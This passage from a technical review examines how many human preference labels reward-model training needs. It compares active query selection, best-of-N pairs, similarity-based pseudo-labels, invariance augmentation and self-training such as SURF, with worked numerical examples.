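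In earlier versions, updating the policy this often made performance collapse after a certain number of batches. The policy's training signal for a response was the predicted probability that it would beat the response it was compared with, minus a half. Training therefore made responses predicted to win more likely and those predicted to lose less likely. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal, and the collapse stopped.

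In a test on 1,000 new prompts, the simulated human compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model. Trained on fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy won as often as one trained by the offline method on 200,000. The paper reports that earlier active methods for language models had reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts.

### Fresh responses and chosen pairs

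The two methods differ both in which responses people see and in which pairs the software picks, and both differences contribute to the tenfold saving. The four algorithms that Asghari and colleagues ran make it possible to separate these two effects.

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair sent for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting policy throughout | random |
| Periodic | retrained after every 25,600 labels | random |
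| Online | updated after every 64 labels | two at random from 16 |
| Information-directed | updated after every 64 labels | most disputed of 16 |

The improvement from offline to online comes from fresh responses. Gao and colleagues had only estimated the benefit of labelling a policy's new outputs, but here the online algorithm did much better than the offline one with the same number of labels. The improvement from online to information-directed comes from choosing which pair of responses to label, since both algorithms draw on an equally up-to-date policy. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous, but the tenfold figure compares the first row with the last, so it includes both gains and overstates what better questions achieve on their own.

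The comparison is also imperfect in other ways. Besides using fresh responses, the online algorithm has the affirmative nudge and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses. The information-directed algorithm has a slightly more elaborate output layer, although the team found that this layer did not help the other algorithms. The periodic algorithm can't serve as an intermediate case at 20,000 labels, because it has not yet retrained its policy by then.

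### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected offline. To get there, they fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where a is the number of labels at which the policy draws level with the starting model, and b sets how quickly its remaining losses shrink. Each method has its own a and b. If r is the value of b for the new method divided by its value for the offline method, then setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n^(r−1). A saving of about 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that r is about 2.2.

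The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a prediction that depends mostly on the choice of curve. It is very sensitive to the ratio r. If r were 1.5, a method that saved a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels would save a factor of about 70 at a million. If r were 1, it would still save a factor of 10. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice on each, so the prediction extends the new method's curve to at least five times as many labels as were collected, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If the offline method levelled off at a lower win rate, even a billion labels might not be enough to match the new method. If the new method levelled off, the saving could stay near tenfold.

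Both figures rest on labels simulated by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, converts the difference into a Bradley–Terry probability and uses that probability to draw a winner at random. Asghari and colleagues chose a model much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complicated in the way human ones are. But the simulator's errors follow exactly the formula that the learned reward model assumes. People may also find it harder to judge the pairs on which the heads disagree. If so, choosing those pairs would lower the quality of the labels while raising their expected information, and this kind of simulator would not show the loss of quality.

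The simulator also leaves out the time spent waiting for answers. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next set of responses can be generated. An offline project can send all 200,000 queries to labellers on the same day.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Reward models can also disagree about behaviour that no sensible policy would choose. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two lead to a dead end, and their rewards could be anywhere between −1 and 1. The other two have a known reward of zero and lead somewhere good. A rule that selects comparisons by disagreement about rewards would pick the two dead-end actions, though the answer doesn't affect what the best policy does.

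OPRIDE therefore measures disagreement about value, which is the total future reward a policy can expect. It trains two reward models and derives a value estimate from each. It then looks for two clips X and Y that make

$$\left|\left(V_1(X) - V_1(Y)\right) - \left(V_2(X) - V_2(Y)\right)\right|$$

as large as possible. A pair scores highly when one estimate puts X well ahead and the other puts Y well ahead. After each answer, the software retrains both reward models and both value estimates before it picks another pair.

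The main experiments used recorded robot behaviour with the rewards removed, and only ten queries per task. On seven tasks, Yang and colleagues changed only how the method picked its queries. Choosing queries at random gave an average score of 58, choosing them by disagreement about rewards gave 57, and choosing them by disagreement about value gave 83. Disagreement about rewards did worse than random on four of the seven tasks. So few labels give the reward models little information, and much of their disagreement may concern behaviour that doesn't matter.

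These scores depend partly on the recordings, not just the labels. On a task where the robot pushes an object, a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1 with ten labels. On a sweeping task, the labels clearly helped, as OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero-reward policy scored 29.0. Adding more queries also soon made little difference. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50.3 with ten queries to 79.1 with 30, but only to 79.9 with 100.

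Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE with 15 experienced game players, who each made 50 comparisons per game on five Atari games. OPRIDE scored higher than four other methods on all five. In Breakout, it scored 257, against 154 for the runner-up. However, they describe only queries that OPRIDE selected, so it is unclear how the other methods got their labels. OPRIDE also discounts future reward more heavily where its value estimates vary, so its Atari scores reflect both this precaution and its choice of queries.

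Random selection can also be a strong competitor with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method picked prompts by the policy's uncertainty, then filtered the pairs by the gap between the two responses' rewards. Random selection was hard to beat on the same budget. One possible reason is that a modern language model's responses are already varied and relevant, so a random pair of them is a reasonable question. Asghari and colleagues found a large gain from choosing pairs, but they used a separate reward model with 100 heads, and the policies they trained without a reward model could not compete with that approach.

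How many labels can be saved by choosing questions well should also depend on how hard the particular preferences are to learn. Most theoretical guarantees cover only the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the specific problem, which its authors believe is the first such bound for this task. The paper also provides a simple rule for picking uncertain queries.

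### Pairs that are further apart

A developer can also make pairs more informative without measuring uncertainty. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, May 2026) analyses a common method. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the training pair consists of that response and either a random one of the others or the worst. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

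To see why a larger N helps, consider a simplified version in which the losing response is a separate random draw. Let F be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than a given response. If no single response is very likely, the reward that fits such data best puts a gap of about

$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(\text{better})}{F(\text{worse})}$$

between two responses. For one at the 90th percentile and one at the 60th, the gap is 0.41 when N is 2 and 6.1 when N is 16. A reward model trained on limited data gets every score slightly wrong, and errors of a given size reverse fewer rankings when the gaps are wide.

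The drawback is that the data contain fewer kinds of comparison. In a quarter of ordinary pairs, both responses are below the median. With N = 16, this happens only when all 16 candidates are below the median, or once in 65,536 prompts. The reward model therefore has almost no direct evidence about how to rank poor responses against each other.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with a large reward model as the judge. A reward model trained on 2,048 labels with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 labels with N = 2. The first used a quarter as many labels, but the language model had to write twice as many responses for it (32,768 instead of 16,384).

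But each label takes more work when N is 16, because the judge has to find the best of 16 responses. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which would take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. They put the number at log₂ N, which would be four, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 labels would take 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 they replace. People would save effort only if they could pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is plausible for images but hard to imagine for long texts.

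The advantage of a large N also shrinks as labels accumulate. On UltraFeedback, N = 2 did as well as larger values once there were enough labels. In a test on artificial data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values from 8,192 labels onwards, and with 131,072 labels it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are cheap.

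They also recommend adjusting which responses the language model produces. The gap between two responses widens when more of the other candidates rank between them. For a reward model that has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, that means producing plenty of mediocre but harmless text. On a safety dataset, accuracy improved when they raised the share of low-scoring responses and fell considerably when they raised the share of high-scoring ones. They measured only how well the reward models ranked test pairs and trained no policies, so it is still unknown whether the wider gaps reduce overoptimisation.

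### The time it takes to choose

In robotics, computing which query to ask can take longer than a person needs to answer it. The contractors in the 2017 experiments answered in 3 to 5 seconds. Biyik and colleagues measured how long software took to generate a query in four simulated tasks when it searched for the most informative one each time. The average ranged from 36 seconds for a driving task to 146 seconds for a swimming robot, so 60 queries for the swimmer would take almost two and a half hours.

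Selecting queries in batches reduces the computing time, because the slow calculation happens once per batch. With batches of ten, the time fell to about 3 or 4 seconds per query. Part of this drop came from the batch methods picking from 500,000 queries prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method built each query from scratch. Several people can also answer a batch at the same time.

The drawback of choosing ten queries at once is that the software must pick the tenth before it knows the answers to the first nine. If it takes the ten with the highest expected information, it tends to get ten versions of the same question. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten queries from a shortlist of 200.

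Biyik and colleagues get round this with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two equally informative queries with similarity s, where 1 means identical, the score of the pair is proportional to

$$1 - s^2$$

A pair of identical queries scores 0, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and a pair of unrelated queries scores 1. More informative queries also raise the score, so the method balances informativeness and variety. It builds the batch by adding the query that raises the total score most.

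In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, this method learned fastest in four of five tasks. The worst of the six batch methods overall was the one that took the ten most informative queries and ignored overlap between them. The simulated users made no errors, and their rewards were weighted sums of features chosen by hand, which makes the problem much easier than scoring text.

In a study of two of the tasks, ten people also answered 150 queries for each. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing an object into the person's preferred basket. The study did not include a group that answered random queries, so it doesn't show how many human labels the method saved.

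The language-model experiment used larger batches, but each of its 64 queries came from a different prompt, which makes exact repeats unlikely. Most of its extra computing went into generating text. Each round produced 2,048 responses for 64 labels, or 32 per label.

### Large savings on a flat curve

A tenfold saving is compatible with a reward that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, because on so flat a curve it takes an enormous number of extra labels to match a small improvement in the reward. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the ceiling on the gain from 4.45 to 5.80, or 30%. Any method that made a policy 30% better at a million labels could therefore be credited with a thousandfold saving. That is a large cut in cost for a developer who is content with the present quality, but a modest step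 for one who wants a much better policy.

The slow growth also depends on the assumption that whoever picks the pairs has no information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, where earlier answers guide later queries, to future work. Disagreement-based selection violates this assumption because it uses earlier labels, and best-of-N pairs violate it because the judge picks the winner before the pair exists.

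Their model gives a rough idea of what adaptive collection might change. In their construction, the annotator compares every pair in a fixed set, so 300,000 comparisons rank 774 responses. Suppose instead that the annotator never makes mistakes and uses a sorting algorithm that chooses each comparison based on earlier results. Sorting m responses takes about m log₂ m comparisons, so 300,000 would rank nearly 21,000 responses. Comparing every pair of them would take about 218 million comparisons, some 700 times as many. With a large enough divergence budget, sorting raises the expression for the gain from 2.02 to 3.27, still below the ceiling of 4.17.

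In this idealised case, the saving keeps growing as labels are added, as Asghari and colleagues predict. The gain itself still grows very slowly. Other fixed designs might do better than comparing every pair, and real labellers make mistakes, so a factor of 700 is far more than anyone should expect in practice.

The model leaves out two features of real training. It assumes independent rewards, so it ignores what a well-chosen query reveals about similar responses. It also assumes a fixed pool of responses and a fixed starting point. The policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* continually writes new responses, and its KL penalty keeps it close to a running average of its own recent versions, so it can move steadily away from where it began. The model's ceiling therefore doesn't apply to that experiment. Only longer runs, preferably with people answering the queries, can show whether the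 experiment's saving grows with the number of labels.

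## Can one human answer be spread over similar cases?

If a person prefers A to B, they should usually also prefer behaviour similar to A over behaviour similar to B. A program can therefore use one human answer to label other similar pairs, and add these pseudo-labels to the training data without asking more questions.

How well this works depends on how similarity is measured. Researchers have tried hand-written distance formulas and distances measured inside neural networks trained for other purposes.

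### A distance written by hand

In the simplest example, from *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni trained a policy to look for a goal in a square maze with sides of length 1. They began with 100 random paths of 20 steps, each step covering 0.02. Two paths counted as similar if the straight-line distance between them was at most 0.2 at every step. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,115 were dissimilar. The title refers to a branch of AI that models debates, and the method treats dissimilar paths as opposing arguments.

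The labels then spread in four steps:

1. The software collects the paths into groups. Every path in a group is close to every other, and each group is as large as this rule allows. A path can belong to several groups.
2. A person watches pairs of dissimilar paths in short videos and picks the better path in each, 100 or 200 times in all.
3. The software ranks the groups. If paths from group P beat paths from group Q three times and lost once, P ranks above Q. A sorting algorithm turns such results into a complete ranking.
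4. In each of the 4,115 dissimilar pairs, the path whose best group ranks higher gets the winning label.

This is how 100 human labels become 4,115 training labels, about 41 for each human label. The group vote can overrule a person. In the example of P and Q, the path from P that lost its comparison can still be labeled the winner of that same pair. This corrects the human label if the person misclicked, but erases it if they had noticed a real exception. With only 100 human labels, many pairs of groups may have none connecting them. The count is then 0 to 0, but the ranking still has to put one group above the other.

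Each row below comes from one reward model and three policies trained on it. The distances are averages, on a scale where 1 is furthest from the goal.

| Labels used for training | Held-out accuracy | Distance to goal after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human | 0.798 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 4,115 spread from those 100 | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.632 | 0.689 |
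| 200 human | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| 4,115 spread from those 200 | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| none (true reward) | – | 0.725 | 0.654 | 0.646 |

With 100 labels, spreading each label over similar cases raised held-out accuracy by about five percentage points. With 200, it made no real difference to accuracy, but the policy got much closer to the goal. This is an early sign that a policy can improve even when held-out accuracy doesn't.

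Ward and colleagues warn that a shorter distance to the goal doesn't necessarily mean a better policy, because an agent may have to move away from the goal to get round a wall. That may be why one learned reward seems to beat the true reward in the table. They therefore also checked whether the agent moved meaningfully through the maze, and concluded that spreading the labels improved the policy with both 100 and 200 labels. The policy trained on 100 unspread labels had learned only to move downwards.

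Spreading answers over similar cases helped even when none were missing. When a program supplied correct simulated labels for all 4,115 pairs, replacing them with labels derived from a ranking of the groups raised accuracy from 0.895 to 0.954. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the labels' more regular pattern, which is easier for a network to predict.

The method failed when the team ran it in a loop, with each new policy supplying the paths for the next round. After 15 minutes, the version without spreading had used 131 preferences and reached a distance of 0.762, while the version with spreading had used 773 and was stuck at 0.969. Ward and colleagues call this surprising and do not identify a cause. The fixed threshold of 0.2 may be the cause. In the loop, all paths started from the same point and were short at first. Two paths that set off in opposite directions need six steps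 to get more than 0.2 apart, so very different choices would have counted as similar early on.

### One correct answer, 300 wrong labels

Straight-line distance also ignores the walls of the maze. Suppose ten paths run along a corridor that leads to the goal, and ten others run along a dead end just behind the wall. All 20 stay within 0.2 of each other, so they form one group. A second group contains 30 paths elsewhere in the maze, which are worse than the corridor paths but better than the dead-end ones.

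A person compares a corridor path from the first group with one of the 30 paths in the second group and correctly picks the corridor path. The rule then ranks all 20 paths in the first group above all 30 in the second, which produces 20 × 30 = 600 labels. The 300 labels that involve corridor paths are right, but the other 300 are wrong because the rule also ranks the dead-end paths above better ones.

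Only splitting the group would fix the problem. Asking more questions would not help, because if enough people compared dead-end paths with the 30 others, the second group would move to the top and the 300 labels on the corridor paths would become the wrong ones. Random misclicks tend to cancel out, but these errors are all in the same direction, so the reward model learns that the dead end is good.

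### Distance inside a language model

There is no known formula for how similar two text answers are in the ways that matter to people. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) instead uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to summarise text. The last layer of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, produces an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each prompt-response pair. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

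The method, called LENS, makes new training pairs without writing any new text. It trains a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each embedding to a code of 16 numbers and rebuild the original from it. Training also pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses apart. LENS then adds a little random noise to a code and rebuilds an embedding from it, which gives a slightly different version of the response. It labels the altered versions of preferred responses as better than those of rejected responses, and trains a small reward model on the real and artificial pairs together. Nobody can check the artificial pairs by reading them, because they exist only as lists of numbers.

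Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the noise can disturb a preference. Consider the best reward that a network of this kind could learn from unlimited data. If it puts a gap g between the original winner and loser, then with high probability the gap between their altered versions is at least

$$g - 2L(Gt + \varepsilon)^{a}$$

Here t is a limit on the size of the noise, G is the most that rebuilding can magnify that noise, and ε is the largest error the autoencoder makes on an unaltered embedding. L and a (where a is at most 1) limit how quickly the reward can change between neighbouring embeddings. The bound includes a factor of 2 because both the winner and the loser move. If L is 0.5, a is 1 and Gt + ε is 1, the gap between their rewards can shrink by at most 1. A winner that led by 3 still leads by at least 2, but one that led by 0.5 may now lose.

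The limits L and a express the assumption that close responses deserve similar rewards. But changing a single word can turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice. If such a change barely moves the embedding, L has to be very large and the guarantee is worthless. Tao and colleagues did not estimate L or G, so the formula alone can't show how many altered pairs keep the right order. They checked this with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs. By its scores, 93.9% of the altered pairs kept the right order, and the average gap in score fell only from 2.86 to 2.64.

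They also offer a proof that the artificial pairs improve the reward model as long as there are at least 66 real ones. The last step of that proof appears to reverse an inequality. With N real pairs and the constants they measured, the artificial pairs lower the bound on the reward model's error only if

$$0.37 \times N^{0.24} < 1$$

and this holds for fewer than 66 pairs, not more. For 1,000 pairs, the left side is about 1.9, and no number of artificial pairs would lower the bound. The reason is that the error from having few labels shrinks faster as real data accumulate than the error from imperfect copying does. A worse bound doesn't mean worse results, but the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

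Those experiments are encouraging. The team started with 1,000 labelled pairs from each of two public collections, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries of Reddit posts, and expanded each set to eight times its size. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new responses, and a larger public reward model supplied the gold reward for each pick.

| Source of the extra pairs | Chatbot answers, before | After | Summaries, before | After |
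|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, ranked by a reward model trained on over 100,000 examples | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to the 4,096 numbers | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS did better than generating new text, even though that text was ranked using far more labelled data. It also took only 0.2 hours to generate the pairs, instead of 3.6. Adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, so closeness among the original 4,096 numbers was not a good enough guide. The compressed code helped because training had shaped it around the differences between preferred and rejected responses. The amount of noise also mattered. In tests with a fourfold expansion, a variance of 0.01 gave a gold reward of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1.

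LENS improved the results at every dataset size Tao and colleagues tried, from 100 to 50,000 real pairs, but real labels were still needed. With 100 real pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 from 1,000 real pairs and no copies. No people judged the responses in these tests, so the 93.9% and the gold rewards depend on other reward models.

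### Distance inside a video model

People judge a robot by watching it, so a network trained on video might measure the similarity of two robot behaviors better than a comparison of joint positions would. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained on instructional videos of people doing everyday tasks. The network turns each clip of a robot into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how alike the clips are.

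The method, VOTP, starts with ten labelled pairs, or 20 clips. For each unlabelled pair of clips, X and Y, it uses optimal transport to work out which of the 20 resemble X and which resemble Y. Optimal transport was originally developed to find the lowest-cost way of moving material from one set of places to another. Here, each labelled clip sends out an equal share of the weight, X and Y each receive half of the total, and the dissimilarity between two clips takes the place of the cost of moving material between two places.

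Take a single labelled pair in which A beat B. A and B each have a weight of 0.5 to send. Suppose the cheapest plan, after some deliberate smoothing that speeds up the calculation, is this:

| | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|
| From A (winner) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From B (loser) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

To measure the evidence that X beats Y, the software multiplies the two matches in the same order and subtracts the product of the two in the reverse order: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The highest possible value is 0.25, so dividing by it gives a score of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ten labelled pairs, the software adds up the evidence from all of them before scaling it. It keeps the pseudo-label only if the score is far enough from zero. A stricter threshold gives fewer but more reliable pseudo-labels. In the simulated tasks, the threshold ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

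Here, every labelled clip counts in proportion to how well it matches, whereas in the maze a path was either inside a group or outside it. Luu and colleagues also tried copying the label of the most similar labelled pair, but this produced worse policies.

The tests of VOTP used recordings of two simulated walking and hopping robots and of a robot arm that did four jobs, such as opening a door. Each task had ten labelled pairs. The walking and hopping tasks also had 10,000 unlabelled pairs each, and the arm tasks had 50,000 each. Nearly all the labels in the main tests were simulated. The averages below include a baseline policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere.

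| Training signal | Walking and hopping (score) | Arm tasks (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward everywhere | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| 10 labelled pairs | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| 10 labelled pairs and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 92.8 | 67.6 |
| Simulated labels instead of pseudo-labels | 92.4 | 80.1 |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, pseudo-labels spread from ten answers did as well as thousands of correct labels. On the arm tasks, ten labels alone did worse than a reward of zero, presumably because the reward model had learned something false from them. VOTP more than doubled the success rate of the ten labels alone, but beat the zero reward by only 16 points.

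The accuracy of the pseudo-labels varied widely between tasks. On one walking task, 98.8% agreed with the true reward. On a task where the arm sweeps a puck into a hole, only 67.0% did, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The success rate on that task rose from 46.6% with zero reward to 57.6%. Without a known reward to check against, a developer would need more human labels to find out how accurate the pseudo-labels were.

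Real human answers worked nearly as well as simulated ones, with average scores of 75.5 and 78.6 across seven sets of recordings. The largest drop was on a walking task, from 108.1 with simulated answers to 90.8 with human ones. A policy trained with zero reward scored 100.7 on the same recordings, so spreading the human answers may have hurt performance there, although scores varied by about 7 points from run to run.

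Luu and colleagues also tried VOTP on a physical robot arm. With five human labels, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts using VOTP and in five using a policy trained on the labels alone. With ten labels, it opened a drawer seven times using VOTP and five times using the labels-only policy. These results show that the method can work outside a simulator, but there were too few trials to tell how large the benefit is.

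### Changes that should make no difference

VOTP also worked when the unlabelled clips differed from the labelled ones in lighting, textures or moving backgrounds. On the door and drawer tasks, average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% for matching clips. Lighting doesn't affect whether a drawer is open, so a good measure of closeness shouldn't depend on it.

A developer can also train this into a reward model directly, by changing something that shouldn't affect people's preferences and keeping the preference label the same. SURF, another method for robots, does this by trimming clips in time. For text, the obvious things to change are length and style, because reward models often learn to favour a particular length or style that preferred answers in the training data happen to share.

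The earlier example of accuracy and length shows why this can help more than extra labels of the usual kind. Three rewards fitted the labelled pairs equally well because the winner was always both more accurate and longer. We can add a pair of equally accurate answers, one a unit longer than the other, and label it a tie. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for a vote each way, and is lowest when the two scores are equal.

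| Learned reward | Score gap on the new pair | Loss for the tie |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0 | 0.69 |
| length | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 × accuracy − 2 × length | −2 | 1.13 |

Only the reward for accuracy reaches the minimum.

One way to make such pairs is to have a language model paraphrase an answer and label the two versions a tie. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, point out that rewording can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong. They prefer to keep the answers as they are and change the question. For example, a long and a short answer about baking bread can both be paired with a question about tax. Neither is any use, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. This method doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance.

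Ties alone could teach a reward model to ignore every difference between answers, so the method, Crome, also creates pairs that differ in something important. A language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version is labelled the winner. Both kinds of pair depend on judgements that no human labeller made. Labelling a pair as a tie assumes that an answer's quality disappears once the question changes, but people would probably still prefer a harmless irrelevant answer to an insulting one.

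That assumption doesn't seem to have caused much trouble in the tests. With a standard Bradley–Terry reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, and accuracy on the safety questions from 69.3% to 84.1%. A rival form of augmentation averaged 83.5% and did better than Crome on the hardest chat questions. In a separate comparison, all the ways of making ties that Srivastava and colleagues tried, including paraphrases, made reward models more robust than the rewritten answers did alone. They kept all the original preference data throughout, so the results show that the same labels can produce a more robust reward model, but not how many of those labels a developer could do without.

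The direction of a reward model's bias isn't always obvious. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models scored longer mathematics answers markedly lower. The paper's model separates the features that should determine the reward from those that should not, and its average score hardly changed with length. But a complete proof may need more lines than a sketch, so removing every effect of length could also remove a sign of quality.

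*DynaCF* (2026) is more cautious. It shortens a preferred answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one, and uses the edited version to estimate how far the reward model relies on length. The edit must keep at least 55% of the wording (75% for code) and, in mathematics and code, every number. If no edit passes, the human label keeps its original weight in training. These checks catch crude damage, but an edit that dropped the word "not" could pass them all. The score might then fall because the answer had become wrong, and the method would wrongly treat the fall as evidence that the reward model relies on length.

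## Can a reward model label its own training data?

Self-training doesn't need the separate network that methods like VOTP use to decide which new pairs resemble the labelled ones. The reward model learns from a small set of human labels, predicts which clip people would prefer in pairs that nobody has judged, and then trains on those predictions as if they were human labels. The extra pairs are easy to get because a robot in training produces far more clips than anyone could watch.

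### One training step in SURF

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its standard form for simulated robots. At each training step, the software draws a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones. The reward model predicts how likely each clip in an unlabelled pair is to win. If one clip's probability is above a threshold, the software pseudo-labels that clip as the winner. Otherwise, it leaves the pair out of that step. The threshold was 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for the rest, so the predicted winner had to lead by at least 4.6 or 6.9 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

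The software then trims both clips in every pair, labelled or not, from 60 moments to a random length between 45 and 55. Both clips in a pair get the same length, because the reward model adds up the rewards of all the moments and a longer clip would have an advantage. The starting points can differ, so one labelled pair yields more than a thousand versions with the same label. Park and colleagues call this temporal cropping. It assumes that a person would give the same label if a few moments were missing from either end.

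Finally, the reward model takes one step to reduce the combined loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{labelled winner}) - \lambda \ln P(\text{pseudo-labelled winner})$$

The second part covers only the pairs that passed the threshold, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets their weight. Since the reward model has changed, its pseudo-labels may differ at the next step.

### What SURF saved

Park and colleagues added these steps to an earlier method called PEBBLE, which lets the robot explore before it gets any labels and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. They tested SURF with simulated labels on six robot-arm tasks and three walking and running tasks.

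With 400 labels, SURF learned to open a window as well as a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to do the same, according to its own earlier paper. SURF matched policies trained on the true reward on four of the six arm tasks. On all three walking and running tasks, SURF beat PEBBLE when both had the same number of labels, either 100 or 1,000 depending on the task.

The method's two parts, pseudo-labels and cropping, each improved PEBBLE on a walking task with 100 labels, and using both worked best. The same was true for opening a window with 400 labels and for hammering with 10,000. On the walking task, the benefit was larger with 50 or 100 labels than with 200 or 400.

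Later tests by other teams were less favourable to SURF. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on five tasks with two label budgets each. On a scale where 1 matches training on the true reward, SURF averaged 0.55 and PEBBLE 0.46, but on a running task with 500 labels, SURF scored 0.56 and PEBBLE 0.86. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported averages over six tasks of 0.43 for SURF and 0.53 for PEBBLE. It gave both methods only 100 labels for opening a window, a quarter of what Park and colleagues had used. With so few labels, the reward model may have been too poor to label anything, although this wouldn't explain why Park and colleagues saw the largest gains with the fewest labels.

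### Confident labels have little to teach

The loss formula explains part of the difficulty. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability p, the label pushes the gap between the two scores wider with a force of

$$1 - p$$

which is the slope of −ln p with respect to that gap. A pseudo-label always goes to the clip that the model already favours, so p is high and the force is small. This table shows the force for an untrimmed pair, with a threshold of 0.95.

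| Model's probability for its favourite | Force of a pseudo-label | Force of a human label that agrees | Force of a human label that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none (below threshold) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | none (below threshold) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model could learn most from pairs to which it gives a probability near 0.5, but the threshold removes them. Lowering the threshold would restore them, but many of their pseudo-labels would be wrong. Park and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.95 to 0.999, and 0.95 gave the worst results. At 0.99, the combined push from four pseudo-labels is at most 0.04, compared with 0.5 from one human label on a pair with a predicted probability of 0.5.

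Cropping partly gets around this limit. The model sets the pseudo-label using the full clips but trains on cropped ones, where its prediction may be less certain. If its confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the gap between prediction and label, which drives the update, rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The reward model is then learning that cropping shouldn't change which clip is preferred, an assumption the researchers built in.

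### How an early mistake grows

Pseudo-labels that each change the model only slightly can still do harm if they all push it in the same direction. In the earlier example, every labelled winner was one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the loser. Suppose people care only about accuracy, but the reward model has learned to give accuracy and length a weight of 1 each. In many of the unlabelled pairs, one response is four units longer and one unit less accurate than the other. The model scores the longer response 4 − 1 = 3 points higher, which gives it a probability of just over 0.95 of being preferred. This passes a threshold of 0.95, so the model wrongly labels the longer response the winner.

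Each unit of force from these pairs raises the weight on length by 4 and lowers the weight on accuracy by 1. Once the forces add up to 0.2, the weight on length is 1.8 and the weight on accuracy is 0.8.

| Pair | Chance that the longer response wins, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longer by 1, more accurate by 1 (the labelled kind) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Longer by 4, less accurate by 1 (pseudo-labelled) | 0.95 | 0.998 |
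| Longer by 1, less accurate by 1 (in neither set) | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The model used to score the two items in the last kind of pair equally, and now it ranks them wrongly. The human labels don't correct this, because they raise both weights by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. The model now fits the human labels better than before, so a check on held-out pairs of the kind humans labeled would miss the problem.

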